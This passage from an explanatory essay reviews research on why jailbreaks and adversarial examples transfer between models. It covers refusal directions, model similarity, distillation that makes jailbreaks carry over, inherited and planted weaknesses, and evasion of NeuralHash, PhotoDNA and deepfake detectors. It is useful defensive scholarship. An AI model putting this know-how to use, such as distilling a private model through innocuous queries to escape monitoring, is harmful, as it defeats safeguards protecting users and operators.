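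Models that rely on the same features should also respond to small changes in similar ways. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* makes this idea measurable by comparing the two models' gradients. Let *g*ₛ be the substitute's gradient for some picture and *g*ₜ the target's. The attacker changes the picture by a small amount ε in the direction of *g*ₛ, which does the most damage to the substitute. If the error rises in a roughly straight line over such a short distance, the target's error rises by about

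ε × ‖*g*ₜ‖ × cos θ,

where ‖*g*ₜ‖ is the length of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. The length measures how sensitive the target is to small changes. At an angle of 0°, the attack does as much damage as one developed on the target itself. At 60° it does half as much, and at 90° it does none.

Similarity affects only the angle between the two gradients. An attack does 2ε of damage to a target with a sensitivity of 4 and an angle of 60°, twice as much as it does to a target with a sensitivity of 1 whose gradient lines up perfectly with the substitute's. A fragile system can therefore be vulnerable to attacks developed on a model that hardly resembles it. This fits the results of the 2025 competition, in which attacks developed on many other models worked against the least resistant agents.

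Experiments with handwritten digits, Android malware and photographs of faces confirmed that both factors matter, and showed that simple models usually make better substitutes than complex ones. A complex model's error tends to rise and fall erratically as the input changes, and an attack that depends on one of those fluctuations may fail even on a model of the same kind trained on different data. An attacker may therefore do better with a simple public model than with one whose design is closer to the target's.

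### What predicts transfer between language models

Both explanations began with classifiers. A jailbreak has the more specific aim of stopping a language model from refusing. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked for what makes a jailbreak that works in one case work in others. They studied strings of apparent nonsense, found by computer search, that an attacker adds to the end of a harmful request. For each of four small open models, they produced 100 strings for each of 100 requests, then tried every string on all the other requests.

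Earlier researchers had found that a language model's activations differ consistently between harmful and harmless requests. Subtracting the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gives a "refusal direction". Adding this direction to the activations tends to make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it tends to make the model comply with harmful ones.

Ball and colleagues found that an attack string was most likely to work on a new request if it pushed the model's activations strongly away from the refusal direction. An increase of one standard deviation in this push multiplied the odds of success by about 4 to 35, depending on the model. Similarity in meaning between the old and new requests mattered much less, multiplying the odds by at most 1.9. Attacks therefore seem to carry over because they weaken refusal in general, not because the requests are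 alike.

Most of this analysis concerns transfer between requests on a single model. The researchers examined transfer between only two models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Strings they developed on Llama, the more resistant model, worked better on Qwen than strings developed on Qwen worked on Llama. The agent competitions showed the same pattern. The push away from refusal again predicted the success of transfer from Llama to Qwen. In the other direction, so few attacks succeeded that no factor had a statistically detectable effect.

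An attacker can measure how a string changes the internal state of a substitute model, but not of a private one. To know whether the string will affect both models the same way, the attacker needs some measure of how similar they are internally.

### Measuring the similarity of two models

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compared 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. The researchers applied 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 test inputs, and collected ten answers to each input from every model, about two million in all. An automated judge scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (harmful and fully helpful).

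They measured a jailbreak's strength by the average of its ten scores, and counted it as a success if the highest score reached 0.5. If a model refuses nine times and then gives an answer that scores 0.8, the jailbreak has a strength of only 0.08 but still counts as a success. A single answer would have been a poor guide, because for nearly one input in five the ten scores included both a 0 and a 1.

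To compare the models internally, the researchers used 10,000 harmless prompts. Each model turns a prompt into a long list of numbers at every layer, and two prompts are neighbours if their lists are close together. At a layer about 80% of the way through each model, the researchers found the 100 nearest neighbours of every prompt and recorded a link from the prompt to each of them. The similarity of two models is the number of links they have in common divided by the number of different links in either:

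similarity = | *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂ | / | *G*₁ ∪ *G*₂ |,

where *G*₁ and *G*₂ are the two sets of links. The calculation is easy to do by hand with four prompts, A to D, and one neighbour each.

| Prompt | Nearest neighbour in model 1 | Nearest neighbour in model 2 | Same link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | B | yes |
| B | A | A | yes |
| C | D | D | yes |
| D | C | A | no |

The models share three of five different links, because D has a different neighbour in each model. Their similarity is therefore 3/5, or 0.6, although they agree on three prompts out of four. The measure is strict at every level of agreement. In the real experiment, two models that agreed on half of all neighbours would score only 0.33. But two models that chose neighbours at random would agree on about one in a hundred and score about 0.005, so models that score even 0.3 have a great deal in common.

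The measure depends only on which prompts are close together, so it can compare models whose lists differ in length or arrange the same information differently. Because the prompts are harmless, the measure also does not depend on how the models refuse.

Angell and colleagues then measured how well a jailbreak's strength on one model (the source) predicted its success on another (the target), across all 380 source-target pairs. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer by this measure, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. Similarity and transfer were more closely correlated among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

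The owner of a private system can look inside their model and compare it with each popular public one, which an outsider cannot do. A high similarity score would suggest that attacks on the public model deserve attention, but a low score would not show that the system is safe, because a fragile target can share weaknesses with a model unlike it.

"Transfer" in these comparisons means the chance that, given one jailbreak that works on the target and one that doesn't, the one that works was also the stronger on the source. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect prediction 1. This score is different from the transfer rate. Suppose that 500 jailbreaks work on the source and only ten of them work on the target. The transfer rate is 2%, but the score is 1 if those ten were also the strongest on the source. High similarity may therefore help an attacker choose which jailbreaks to try, even if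 few of them work on the target.

The researchers also chose the layer at 80% depth because it predicted transfer best, which probably makes the relationship look somewhat stronger than it would with a layer chosen in advance. The study covered only open text models with at most 70 billion parameters, so it does not show how similar the largest private models are to any public one.

### Training one model on another's answers

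A correlation between similarity and transfer might have some other cause, such as two developers using the same safety data. Angell and colleagues therefore tried to make models more similar to see whether transfer increased. They trained a model from one family (the student) on answers from a model in another family (the teacher). They gave the teacher roughly 52,000 instructions, all of them harmless. They also mixed some of the student's own refusals of harmful requests into the training data so that it would not lose its safeguards.

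In one of the three pairs, a Gemma model taught a Qwen model, and their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Of 100 nearest neighbours, the two models agreed on about 44 before the training and about 59 after it. Similarity in the other two pairs rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student also became more successful on the teacher, whether they came from the standard collection or were newly developed on the student.

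The teacher never answered a harmful request during this process, but its ordinary answers were enough to make the student a better model for practising attacks on the teacher. An attacker who can use a private chatbot could in principle train a public model on its answers in the same way, and a monitoring system that looks for suspicious requests would not flag any of the questions. The owner might still notice the volume, since tens of thousands of requests from one customer are unusual. The result also gives developers a security reason to restrict large-scale distillation, which Amodei opposes mainly on other grounds.

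In the Proofpoint case, researchers imitated the decisions they wanted to evade. Here, the student learned how the teacher answers everyday questions, and in doing so acquired some of the teacher's weaknesses.

The experiment covered only three pairs of open models, each trained once with the same settings, so it does not show how well the method would work against a large private model with separate filters. Similarity rose quickly and then levelled off early in training, but transfer did not follow the same curve. The researchers suggest that this is because they measured similarity at one layer, whereas a jailbreak depends on the whole model. Training on another model's answers may also change style or obedience in ways the measure misses, so the rise in similarity may not fully explain the transfer.

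Training a small Llama model on a larger one barely changed how similar they were. Developers often make the smaller models in a family from the larger ones, or train them on the same data, so the two may already have been very similar. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), the later conference version of the study, treats transfer as a result of similar internal representations rather than an accident of weak safety training.

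### Why images need a closer match than text

Text jailbreaks often carry over between models, but the image jailbreaks that Schaeffer and colleagues tested mostly did not. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference by what the attack changes. Attacks on the input can carry over because every model receives the input in the same form, but attacks on a model's internal numbers tend not to, because those numbers have meaning only within that model.

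Suppose two models always give the same answers. Both store two numbers for each input but use only one to decide. The first model uses the number in position one, and the second uses the number in position two. Any change to the input affects both models' answers equally, because they compute the same function. But if an attacker adds something directly to the stored number in position one, only the first model's answer changes.

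Real models store thousands of numbers, and the important information can be spread across them in any direction. Gupta and colleagues prove that if one model's internal space is a random rotation of the other's, an internal attack on the first has, on average, an effect on the second of about

√( 2 / (π*H*) )

of the original size, where *H* is how many numbers the model stores at that point. For 4,096 numbers, a common size, this is about 1.2%, and the effect is as likely to work against the attacker as for them.

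Experiments followed the same pattern. The researchers trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. Attacks that changed the pictures carried over between classifiers, but attacks that changed a classifier's internal numbers rarely did. Internal attacks also failed to carry over between separately developed language models. The researchers then trained one Llama model further on three different datasets and saved it at several stages, which gave 13 closely related models. Internal attacks carried over consistently between these models, often working as well as on the original.

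Cosine similarity measures whether two models' internal numbers point the same way, with 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was above 0.9 for every pair of the 13 relatives and below 0.05 for the separately developed models. But another common measure, which ignores rotation, reached 0.99 (almost identical) for some of the separately developed pairs, even though internal attacks did not carry over between them. A single similarity figure therefore means little unless it is given with the kind of attack it is supposed to predict.

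In many vision-language models, an adapter converts each picture into internal numbers before the language model receives it. Each developer trains its own adapter, so altering a picture is much like altering the model's internal numbers. Text, by contrast, reaches the models in a form they largely share. Gupta and colleagues developed text jailbreaks on two of 16 vision-language models at a time and tried them on the other 14. Success ranged from 0 to 100% and seemed higher where the models contained the same language model. An attack also transferred when the researchers bypassed the adapter and calculated it directly on the numbers the adapter outputs.

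A later abstract, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, calls the alignment of internal geometry "the deciding mechanism". That may be too strong for text, since jailbreaks often work on models whose internal geometry is not aligned. The explanation also covers only models with adapters, not those built to process pictures and text together from the start.

### Products built from the same base model

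The 13 relatives of one Llama model resemble the many products that companies fine-tune from a published model. Tan and colleagues tested eight base models and five versions of each, fine-tuned to follow instructions, write code or solve mathematics problems.

With one standard method of calculating jailbreaks, an attacker who developed them on a base model succeeded in 9.4% to 39.6% of attempts on models fine-tuned from it, depending on the base. An attacker who had the fine-tuned model's weights succeeded in 29.6% to 70.2%. Using the base model was therefore between a third and a little over half as effective as using the fine-tuned model.

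That gap offers a company little reassurance, because it shrinks as attack methods improve. Tan and colleagues designed an attack for this situation, and it succeeded in 62.6% to 89.0% of attempts without access to the fine-tuned target. For all eight base models, that was higher than the standard method achieved with full access. They also trained a simple classifier to predict, from a base model's activations alone, whether a jailbreak would survive fine-tuning. For one Llama 2 model, it was right about 75% of the time, even for a fine-tuned descendant not used in its training. The published base model therefore already contains much of what determines whether a weakness is inherited.

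Fine-tuning can also add weaknesses. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) compares a cybersecurity model with a Llama 3.1 model of the same architecture. Both can judge whether a computer command looks dangerous, and they use much the same internal process. In the cybersecurity model, fine-tuning concentrated the decision in fewer components and tied it more closely to particular written forms of a command. This created ways to evade the model that ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal. Its owner would need to know about attacks on Llama and also look for flaws that Llama doesn't have.

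Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) treats this as a supply-chain risk, because organisations download fine-tuned models from public sites without repeating the original safety training. Its sample deliberately includes models trained not to refuse, so it cannot show how common the problem is. A product that has lost some of its safeguards may be easier to attack than its base model, so attacks that failed on the base model could succeed on the product.

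Someone can also plant a weakness in a model so that it appears in models later built from it. *Watch your steps* describes a tampered language model that behaves normally until a user fine-tunes it on their own data, then becomes harmful. Outsiders who tested only the published model might find nothing wrong.

### When a shared base matters less

In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) found much weaker inheritance of sycophancy, a model's tendency to give up an answer because the user disagrees. This is a flaw even when nobody is attacking the model. They examined 741 saved stages of 30 open models, from early training to release. In each test, they gave the model a short moral story and a verdict they had written for it, and then a user disagreed without offering new evidence.

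Models trained from the same base gave way under pressure on different stories. The researchers tried to predict which stories would make Tülu 3 8B give way, beyond what its behaviour without pressure already revealed. Using results from a late stage of its own training removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while using results from a model trained from the same base by other developers or methods removed only 19%. Two models could also have similar average scores but be weak in different places, so a low average for one would reveal little about where the other fails.

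These findings seem to conflict with those of Tan and colleagues because "the same base" meant different things in the two studies. Tan and colleagues started from finished chat models, which already had safety training, and added a fairly small amount of training. Huang and Cai mostly compared models that had gone through long, separate training from the same raw base, which could not yet hold a useful conversation. They also found more inheritance where the later training was narrower. In five models that developers had trained from the raw base with reinforcement learning alone, which rewards good answers without first supplying examples to imitate, the base's behaviour removed between 33% and 94% of the error.

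An owner therefore needs to know more than the name of a product's base model. A product made by lightly fine-tuning a finished chat model probably shares many of that model's weaknesses. A product that a company has put through its own full course of training may share far fewer. This assumes that jailbreaks behave like sycophancy, which nobody has shown.

Model family names are an equally rough guide to shared weaknesses. *Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT models had very similar patterns of weakness across different kinds of jailbreak and harmful request, with correlations of around 0.9. The two Llama 2 models were also alike, but Llama 3 8B was more vulnerable than either. A new version of a model can evidently differ from its predecessor, so testing one does not establish whether the other has the same weakness.

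### Monoculture

Farmers who plant a single variety of a crop can lose the whole harvest to one disease. In 2003 the security specialist Dan Geer and six colleagues applied this comparison to computers in *CyberInsecurity*. Most of the world's computers ran Microsoft's operating systems and had the same flaws, so one piece of malicious software could disable a large share of them at once. Geer and his colleagues considered this a danger to society, separate from the number of flaws in Windows.

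Suppose 100 products each have a 10% chance of being vulnerable to a new attack. On average, ten will be vulnerable. If their weaknesses are unrelated, the number will usually be close to ten, and the chance that all 100 are vulnerable is practically zero. If they share one base model and inherit exactly the same flaws, the average is still ten, but there is a 10% chance that all of them are vulnerable and a 90% chance that none are. An insurer, or a government that depends on all 100, would much prefer products with unrelated weaknesses.

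Published base models move the market towards the second situation, though not all the way, since fine-tuned products differ from one another. They also have the usual advantage of a monoculture, because many people examine the same system and one good repair could help everyone who installs it.

Buying models from different developers may provide less variety than it appears to. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture shared more errors, but so did larger and more accurate models, even when their developers and architectures differed.

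These were ordinary mistakes, not attacks, but they fit the hypothesis, discussed by both Angell and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues, that models grow more alike internally as they become more capable. If that continues, attacks that now work only between closely related models might begin to work between unrelated ones, and a public model could expose private systems whose developers never used it.

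## Does secrecy about a defence protect it?

In an 1883 article on military ciphers, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher should stay safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Cryptographers still follow this rule, which the mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened to "the enemy knows the system".

A key is a short secret that users can change every day, so an army that loses a cipher machine can issue a new key and keep using its other machines. If the army's messages were safe only while the machine's design was secret, it would have to replace every machine.

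Under Kerckhoffs's rule, a system must stay secure even if its design leaks. An owner can follow the rule without publishing the design.

Researchers who study adversarial examples adopted the rule as a standard for testing, so they count a defence as broken if it works only while its design is secret. The nine defences that Athalye and colleagues re-examined in 2018 were all supposed to meet this standard.

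The standard is a good test of whether a defence is sound, but it doesn't help the owner of an unsound defence decide whether to keep it secret. Most owners are in that position, since the re-examinations described earlier broke nearly every defence they covered.

### What could play the part of the key

Besides being easy to change, a cryptographic key is useless to an attacker unless every bit is correct. Someone who guesses 127 of a key's 128 bits correctly gets gibberish when decrypting with it, and normally can't tell that the guess was close.

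The weights are the part of a learned model most like a cryptographic key, because they differ every time a developer trains it from a new random starting point. But they are expensive to replace, and an attacker may not need them, because a substitute model with entirely different weights can be good enough.

Random numbers are much easier to change. Several of the defences broken in 2018 altered each picture at random before classifying it, so the attacker could not predict the alteration. The attackers got around this by looking for changes to a picture that worked on average over many alterations, so they did not need to know the secret number.

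An owner could also keep several defences and hide which one is in use. This secret is small and fairly easy to change, and one can measure how much protection it adds.

### Matching the target's defence

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured how much it helps an attacker to know only whether an image classifier has any defence against adversarial examples. They collected 190 classifiers and dropped nine that did not run with every attack, leaving 181. Some sorted small pictures into ten classes (the CIFAR-10 collection), and the others sorted photographs into 1,000 classes (ImageNet). The defended models came from RobustBench, the public leaderboard described earlier.

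Eighteen of the models served as substitutes and the other 163 as targets. The researchers prepared nine kinds of attack on the substitutes, without contact with the targets. Each attack could change a pixel by up to about 3% of its range in the small pictures and 1.6% in the photographs. The table gives the average share of pictures that the targets mislabelled when the attacks were prepared on a defended substitute of medium strength.

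| Pictures | Target | No attack | Attack from undefended substitute | Attack from defended substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 6.0% | 77.4% | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 21.3% |
| ImageNet | Undefended | 24.2% | 57.4% | 32.4% |
| ImageNet | Defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.6% |

On average, attackers did better when the substitute matched the target. The difference was large for undefended targets and modest for defended ones. The exceptions were mostly among the weakest attacks, two of which did slightly better against defended ImageNet models when the researchers prepared them on an undefended substitute.

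Earlier researchers had usually tested transfer attacks only with undefended substitutes, which made defended models look safer than they were. On CIFAR-10, the best attack from an undefended substitute added 4.61 percentage points to the error rate of defended targets, while the best attack from a defended substitute added 17.19 points.

Fenaux and colleagues tried ten defended substitutes, from the weakest to the strongest, and found no consistent link between the strength of a substitute's defence and the success of attacks prepared on it. An attacker who knows that a target is defended can therefore download almost any defended model and use it to prepare attacks. RobustBench supplies dozens of these models, although owners can also use them to train their own models against likely attacks.

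### The ImageNet game

If matching helps the attacker, the owner has a reason to hide whether the model is defended. Fenaux and colleagues treated this as a game in which the attacker chooses a substitute and the owner chooses a model, and neither sees the other's choice. The attacker's payoff is the percentage of pictures that the target mislabels, which the owner wants to keep low. These are the payoffs for one of the nine attacks, VNI-FGSM, on ImageNet:

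| | Target undefended | Target defended |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended substitute | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended substitute | 34.84 | 36.41 |

An owner who always defends will face a defended substitute and a payoff of 36.41. The owner can do slightly better by choosing at random. Let *d* be the chance that the owner uses the undefended model. The attacker can then expect

undefended substitute: 58.16*d* + 30.01(1 − *d*) = 30.01 + 28.15*d*

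defended substitute: 34.84*d* + 36.41(1 − *d*) = 36.41 − 1.57*d*

The first amount rises with *d* and the second falls. The attacker will choose the larger, so the owner does best by making them equal. This requires 29.72*d* = 6.40, or *d* = 0.2153. The owner should therefore leave the model undefended 21.53% of the time, which gives the attacker an expected payoff of 36.07 with either substitute.

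If the owner has to reveal which model is running, the owner will choose a defended one, because an undefended model would give the attacker a payoff of 58.16. The attacker then picks a defended substitute, and the payoff is 36.41. That is 0.34 percentage points higher than when the choice is secret, or about one more mislabelled picture in every 300.

Fenaux and colleagues tested nine attacks on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for a total of 18 cases. Disclosure hurt the owner in 11 of them, by between 0.02 and 1.04 percentage points, and had no such effect in the other seven. When the attacker chose among all nine attacks, as a real attacker would, the owner's loss from disclosure was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

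They conclude that a model's owner benefits from hiding whether the model is defended, and take this as a sign of a wider conflict between transparency and security.

### What the owner actually has to hide

The measured differences are small for such a broad conclusion. The averages for 17 defended and 68 undefended ImageNet models differ by a few tenths of a point, and that gap could easily depend on which models happened to be in the collection.

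The owner's loss from disclosure in this example comes from a difference in the models' error rates before any attack. An attack from a defended substitute leaves the undefended models with a lower error rate than the defended ones, 34.84% against 36.41%, but the undefended models also made fewer errors to begin with. The attack added 10.62 percentage points to their error rate and only 8.07 to that of the defended models. If the payoff includes only the errors that the attack adds, defending is the better choice against either substitute, and the owner loses nothing by disclosing the defence. Recalculating all 18 cases this way, from the published averages, leaves a loss from disclosure in only four, the largest about 0.27 points.

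An owner may reasonably care about errors whatever causes them. But in most of these cases, secrecy helped because it sometimes let the owner use a more accurate model without being punished for it.

The more basic objection is that the game lets an owner who discloses announce only a fixed choice, "defended" or "undefended". Suppose the owner instead announces that the model is undefended 21.53% of the time, at random, and hides only the result of each draw. The attacker now knows the whole policy but can still expect a payoff of no more than 36.07, so the owner loses nothing by announcing it.

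This is not a peculiarity of the example. John von Neumann's minimax theorem covers every game in which two players each have a finite number of options and one player's gain is the other's loss. If *a* is the attacker's probability of using an undefended substitute and *V*(*a*, *d*) is the expected payoff, then

min over *d* of [ max over *a* of *V*(*a*, *d*) ] = max over *a* of [ min over *d* of *V*(*a*, *d*) ].

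The left side of the equation gives the outcome when the owner announces the probabilities first and the attacker responds, and the right side gives the outcome when the attacker announces first. The two sides are equal, so disclosing the probabilities would do the owner no harm in any of the 18 cases. This agrees with Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if everything except the key is public. Here the policy is the system and the random draw is the key.

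The draw may be hard to keep secret. If the owner draws once and runs the same model for a year, a leak or a few test pictures could reveal which model it is. If the owner draws again for every picture, the owner has to keep both models running, and an attacker who can send the same picture several times gets several chances to succeed.

The theorem also assumes that everyone already knows the possible attacks and how well each one works. Publishing a defence's details can help attackers invent a new attack, which would add a row to the table. The tests of MELON, the defence against prompt injection described earlier, came closer to measuring this effect. Secrecy helped far more in those tests than in the ImageNet game, but it hardly made MELON safe, because most attacks succeeded even without knowledge of the design.

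### Apple's NeuralHash

Apple faced this question in August 2021, when it announced a plan to detect known child sexual abuse images among photos that customers upload to iCloud. The plan relied on a perceptual hash, a fingerprint that is supposed to stay the same when somebody resizes or compresses a picture. Apple's version, NeuralHash, was a neural network that reduced each picture to 96 bits. The customer's phone would compare the result with an encrypted list of fingerprints from child protection organisations.

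Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* distinguishes two attacks on such a system. In evasion, someone alters an illegal picture until its fingerprint changes. In forgery, someone makes an innocent picture whose fingerprint is on the list, to get another person reported.

Apple (2021) set out its safeguards in a review of threats to the system. Apple would be unable to see any matches until an account had about 30. A second, independent hash on Apple's servers would then check the matching pictures, and human reviewers would look at any that matched again. NeuralHash would be part of the phone's operating system, where security researchers could inspect it.

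On August 18, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar posted a version of NeuralHash extracted from an existing release of the iPhone's software, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021). Within hours, other people had used it to produce a collision, two different pictures with the same fingerprint, as 9to5Mac's *Apple CSAM system tricked, but easy to guard against* describes. The next day, Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) reported two pairs of different, unaltered pictures in ImageNet that had identical fingerprints.

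Apple replied that this was a generic version, not the final one, that it had never meant to keep the algorithm secret, and that the second hash would catch forged matches. The security specialist Bruce Schneier, quoted in *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021), doubted that the second hash had been part of the original design. Apple had left it out of the first announcement, but it was already in the company's threat review, which MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) covered on August 13, so Apple did not invent it in response to the collision.

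Apple had largely followed Kerckhoffs's principle in defending against forgery. The algorithm was open to inspection, and the list of fingerprints served as a kind of key, because a forger has to know which fingerprints to imitate. The security researcher Nicholas Weaver told reporters that a forger could do little more than annoy Apple's reviewers with garbage pictures. But the list was an imperfect key because, as Educated Guesswork points out, anyone who already had one of the listed images could compute its fingerprint.

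The second hash was a secret algorithm rather than a key. To be useful, it also had to make different mistakes from NeuralHash, since otherwise a picture that fooled one would often fool both. Educated Guesswork suggested that Apple publish statistics on how much the two hashes' errors overlapped, which would have let outsiders judge the safeguard without seeing it. Brad Dwyer of Roboflow tried the first colliding pair on CLIP, an OpenAI model that relates pictures to text, and CLIP easily told the two pictures apart. This result is only mildly encouraging, because nobody had designed the pair to fool CLIP.

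Apple had much less protection against evasion. The second hash and the reviewers would see only pictures that NeuralHash had already matched, so they could not catch one that it had missed. Keeping NeuralHash secret would have helped, but Apple was putting it on its customers' phones. A developer who ships a model on devices that strangers own has to expect it to become public, even without publishing anything. People could also avoid scanning more simply by turning off iCloud Photos.

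Apple withdrew the plan after strong criticism over privacy and security, so the second hash never had to face real attackers.

### Microsoft's PhotoDNA

PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with the computer scientist Hany Farid in 2009, does a similar job for more than 150 organisations. Microsoft never published the algorithm. *Squint Hard Enough*, by Prokos, Fendley and colleagues, reports that organisations must sign a confidentiality agreement to get a copy. Microsoft gives no reason, but Prokos and colleagues assume it fears that public analysis would make the system less effective.

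Secrecy did keep researchers away. Athalye, who also led the 2018 re-examination of defences, attributes the small amount of research on PhotoDNA to its closed design. Secrecy may have deterred criminals too, but any who attacked PhotoDNA successfully would have had no reason to announce it.

A compiled copy of PhotoDNA leaked around the time of the NeuralHash collisions. It let people compute fingerprints without showing them how the algorithm worked. Prokos and colleagues used it for both forgery and evasion attacks. They also attacked PDQ, a hash whose full design Facebook had published, and found it somewhat harder to forge than PhotoDNA. PDQ is about ten years younger, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of secrecy, but it does show that a published design isn't necessarily easier to attack than a secret one.

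Outsiders worked out PhotoDNA's design in 2026. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) gave the first mathematical description of a function that produces the same fingerprints as PhotoDNA on a large set of test images. Attacks based on this description succeeded close to 100% of the time and took seconds or minutes on a laptop, whereas earlier attacks had needed hours on many processors and produced only approximate matches. The researchers also recovered rough shapes from the fingerprints, although Microsoft had assured customers that a PhotoDNA hash "is not reversible". CyberInsider reported that Microsoft had confirmed that at least some of the attacks work on the version in use.

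Secrecy had made attacks slower and cruder, but it had not prevented them. The difference between hours on many processors and minutes on a laptop gives some idea of how much it had slowed them. An attacker may not need a copy of the algorithm. In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2021), researchers who could only submit pictures and read the resulting fingerprints evaded several other perceptual hashes with at least 99.9% of 10,000 pictures.

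PhotoDNA's secrecy also made it difficult to check how often it makes mistakes when nobody is attacking it. Farid had estimated that it wrongly matches at most one picture in 50 billion, and the European Commission repeated the figure in 2023. But in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found no published explanation of how he arrived at it. They tested copies of PhotoDNA and NeuralHash, which had leaked or which they had extracted from a phone, on 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces.

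If NeuralHash spread pictures evenly over all possible 96-bit hashes, the first accidental collision should come after about 280 trillion (2⁴⁸) pictures. The researchers found several after about 65,000 (2¹⁶). For PhotoDNA, they found near-matches between different faces after 25,000 to 131,000 pictures, depending on how close a match had to be. Both systems also failed to match more than 20% of the pictures that a person would consider the same.

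The failure to match is probably the more serious result, because the false matches are hard to compare with the companies' claims. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel counted a picture as a false match if it shared a fingerprint with any other picture in the collection, so the rate rises as the collection grows. They estimated that NeuralHash's rate would be 0.06% for a million unblurred faces and 5.46% for 100 million. Apple instead compared 100 million ordinary photographs with the list of known abuse images and found three false matches. Faces may also be unusually hard to tell apart, and the researchers could not test real abuse images.

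Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that Apple reproduced all their results and began looking for solutions. They want companies to publish how such systems are designed and tested. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* covers ordinary use but not attacks, and it still calls PhotoDNA an important tool. People review PhotoDNA's matches before anyone acts on them. But independent researchers could not test it freely until a leak about 12 years after its launch.

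### Who should have deepfake detectors

Deepfake detectors are programs that assess whether somebody has used AI to make or alter a video, picture or recording. Many look for traces this leaves, such as shifting lines on a face. Journalists and human rights groups want access to them, but so do people who make fakes and want to know whether they will be caught.

Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021), in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, argue that a detector becomes easier to evade as more people get access to it. They consulted ten specialists from the media, technology companies and civil society, and described five levels of exposure.

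| What outsiders get | What follows for evasion |
|---|---|
| The trained detector | Any determined forger can learn to hide the traces it looks for |
| Unlimited queries | A determined forger can keep altering a fake until one version passes |
| The design, without the trained weights | Only forgers with the skill, data and computing power to train their own copy gain much |
| Queries for approved users | Forgers have to steal or borrow an account, and the owner may notice |
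| Nothing | Forgers cannot practise, but the detector still misses kinds of fake it has not learned |

Limits on queries matter even for a very good detector. If it catches 99.9% of altered versions of a fake, a forger who keeps trying will need about 1,000 versions on average to get one through.

Leibowicz and colleagues reject the idea that researchers should always publish ways around a detector, even when nobody can fix the weakness. They point out that fraud prevention often relies on a period of secrecy. Kerckhoffs's rule also fits detectors poorly, because nothing in them works like a key. Once forgers learn to remove a trace, the detector's owner has to find a different one. A common way of making fakes is to train the generator against a detector until the detector can no longer tell fake from real, so a published detector can be used directly to make better fakes.

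But they don't recommend complete secrecy either, because if developers shared too little, fewer people would work on detection and most of those who need it would have only outdated tools. They propose giving the strongest detectors to a small trusted group and weaker ones, with limits on queries, to organisations that would vet journalists and other users. Suspicious videos that could do serious harm would then be checked with the stronger detectors. Each use still reveals some information, since a forger whose video gets a warning label learns that the detector caught it.

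Keeping a detector secret also helps only if the detector works. In a 2020 contest run by Facebook, the winning detector was right about 65% of the time on videos from real users, where guessing would score 50%. The detector that did best on videos Facebook had made for the contest scored about 83% on those and about 57% on the users' videos. Nobody had made the users' videos to evade detection, so the detectors failed because the material was unfamiliar.

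Restricting detectors to a trusted group disadvantages people outside it. Leibowicz and colleagues warned that journalists in poorer countries could be left with little access, although they conceded that this may be better than having detectors that work for no one. They also expected detectors that rely on traces left in fakes to stop working once fakes no longer contained them, so they wanted the makers of popular tools to mark their output as synthetic.

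They left open who should get access, what kind of access, and who should decide. Researchers who study the related problem of image matching were still making different choices in 2026 about what to release and to whom. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, with Deryck, published the mathematics behind PhotoDNA, but in their own study they offered their scripts only to legitimate researchers, after an ethical review. Microsoft did not publish details of which attacks work on the deployed version.

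## How fast published flaws are repaired, rediscovered and exploited

Keeping a flaw secret buys time, which helps only if somebody uses it to make repairs. The expected-harm formula given earlier left timing out.

After somebody finds a flaw, they may report it to the developer, who works out a repair and then gets it into the systems people use. These steps have to happen in order, but attackers can start as soon as they know enough. If attackers are ready *A* days after publication and an owner's repair is in place after *R* days, then

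days of exposure = *R* − *A*,

or zero if the repair comes first. With attackers ready after five days and a repair in place after thirty, the system is exposed for 25 days. A finder who tells the developer a month before publishing could reduce that to nothing, provided the repair exists and reaches the owner in time.

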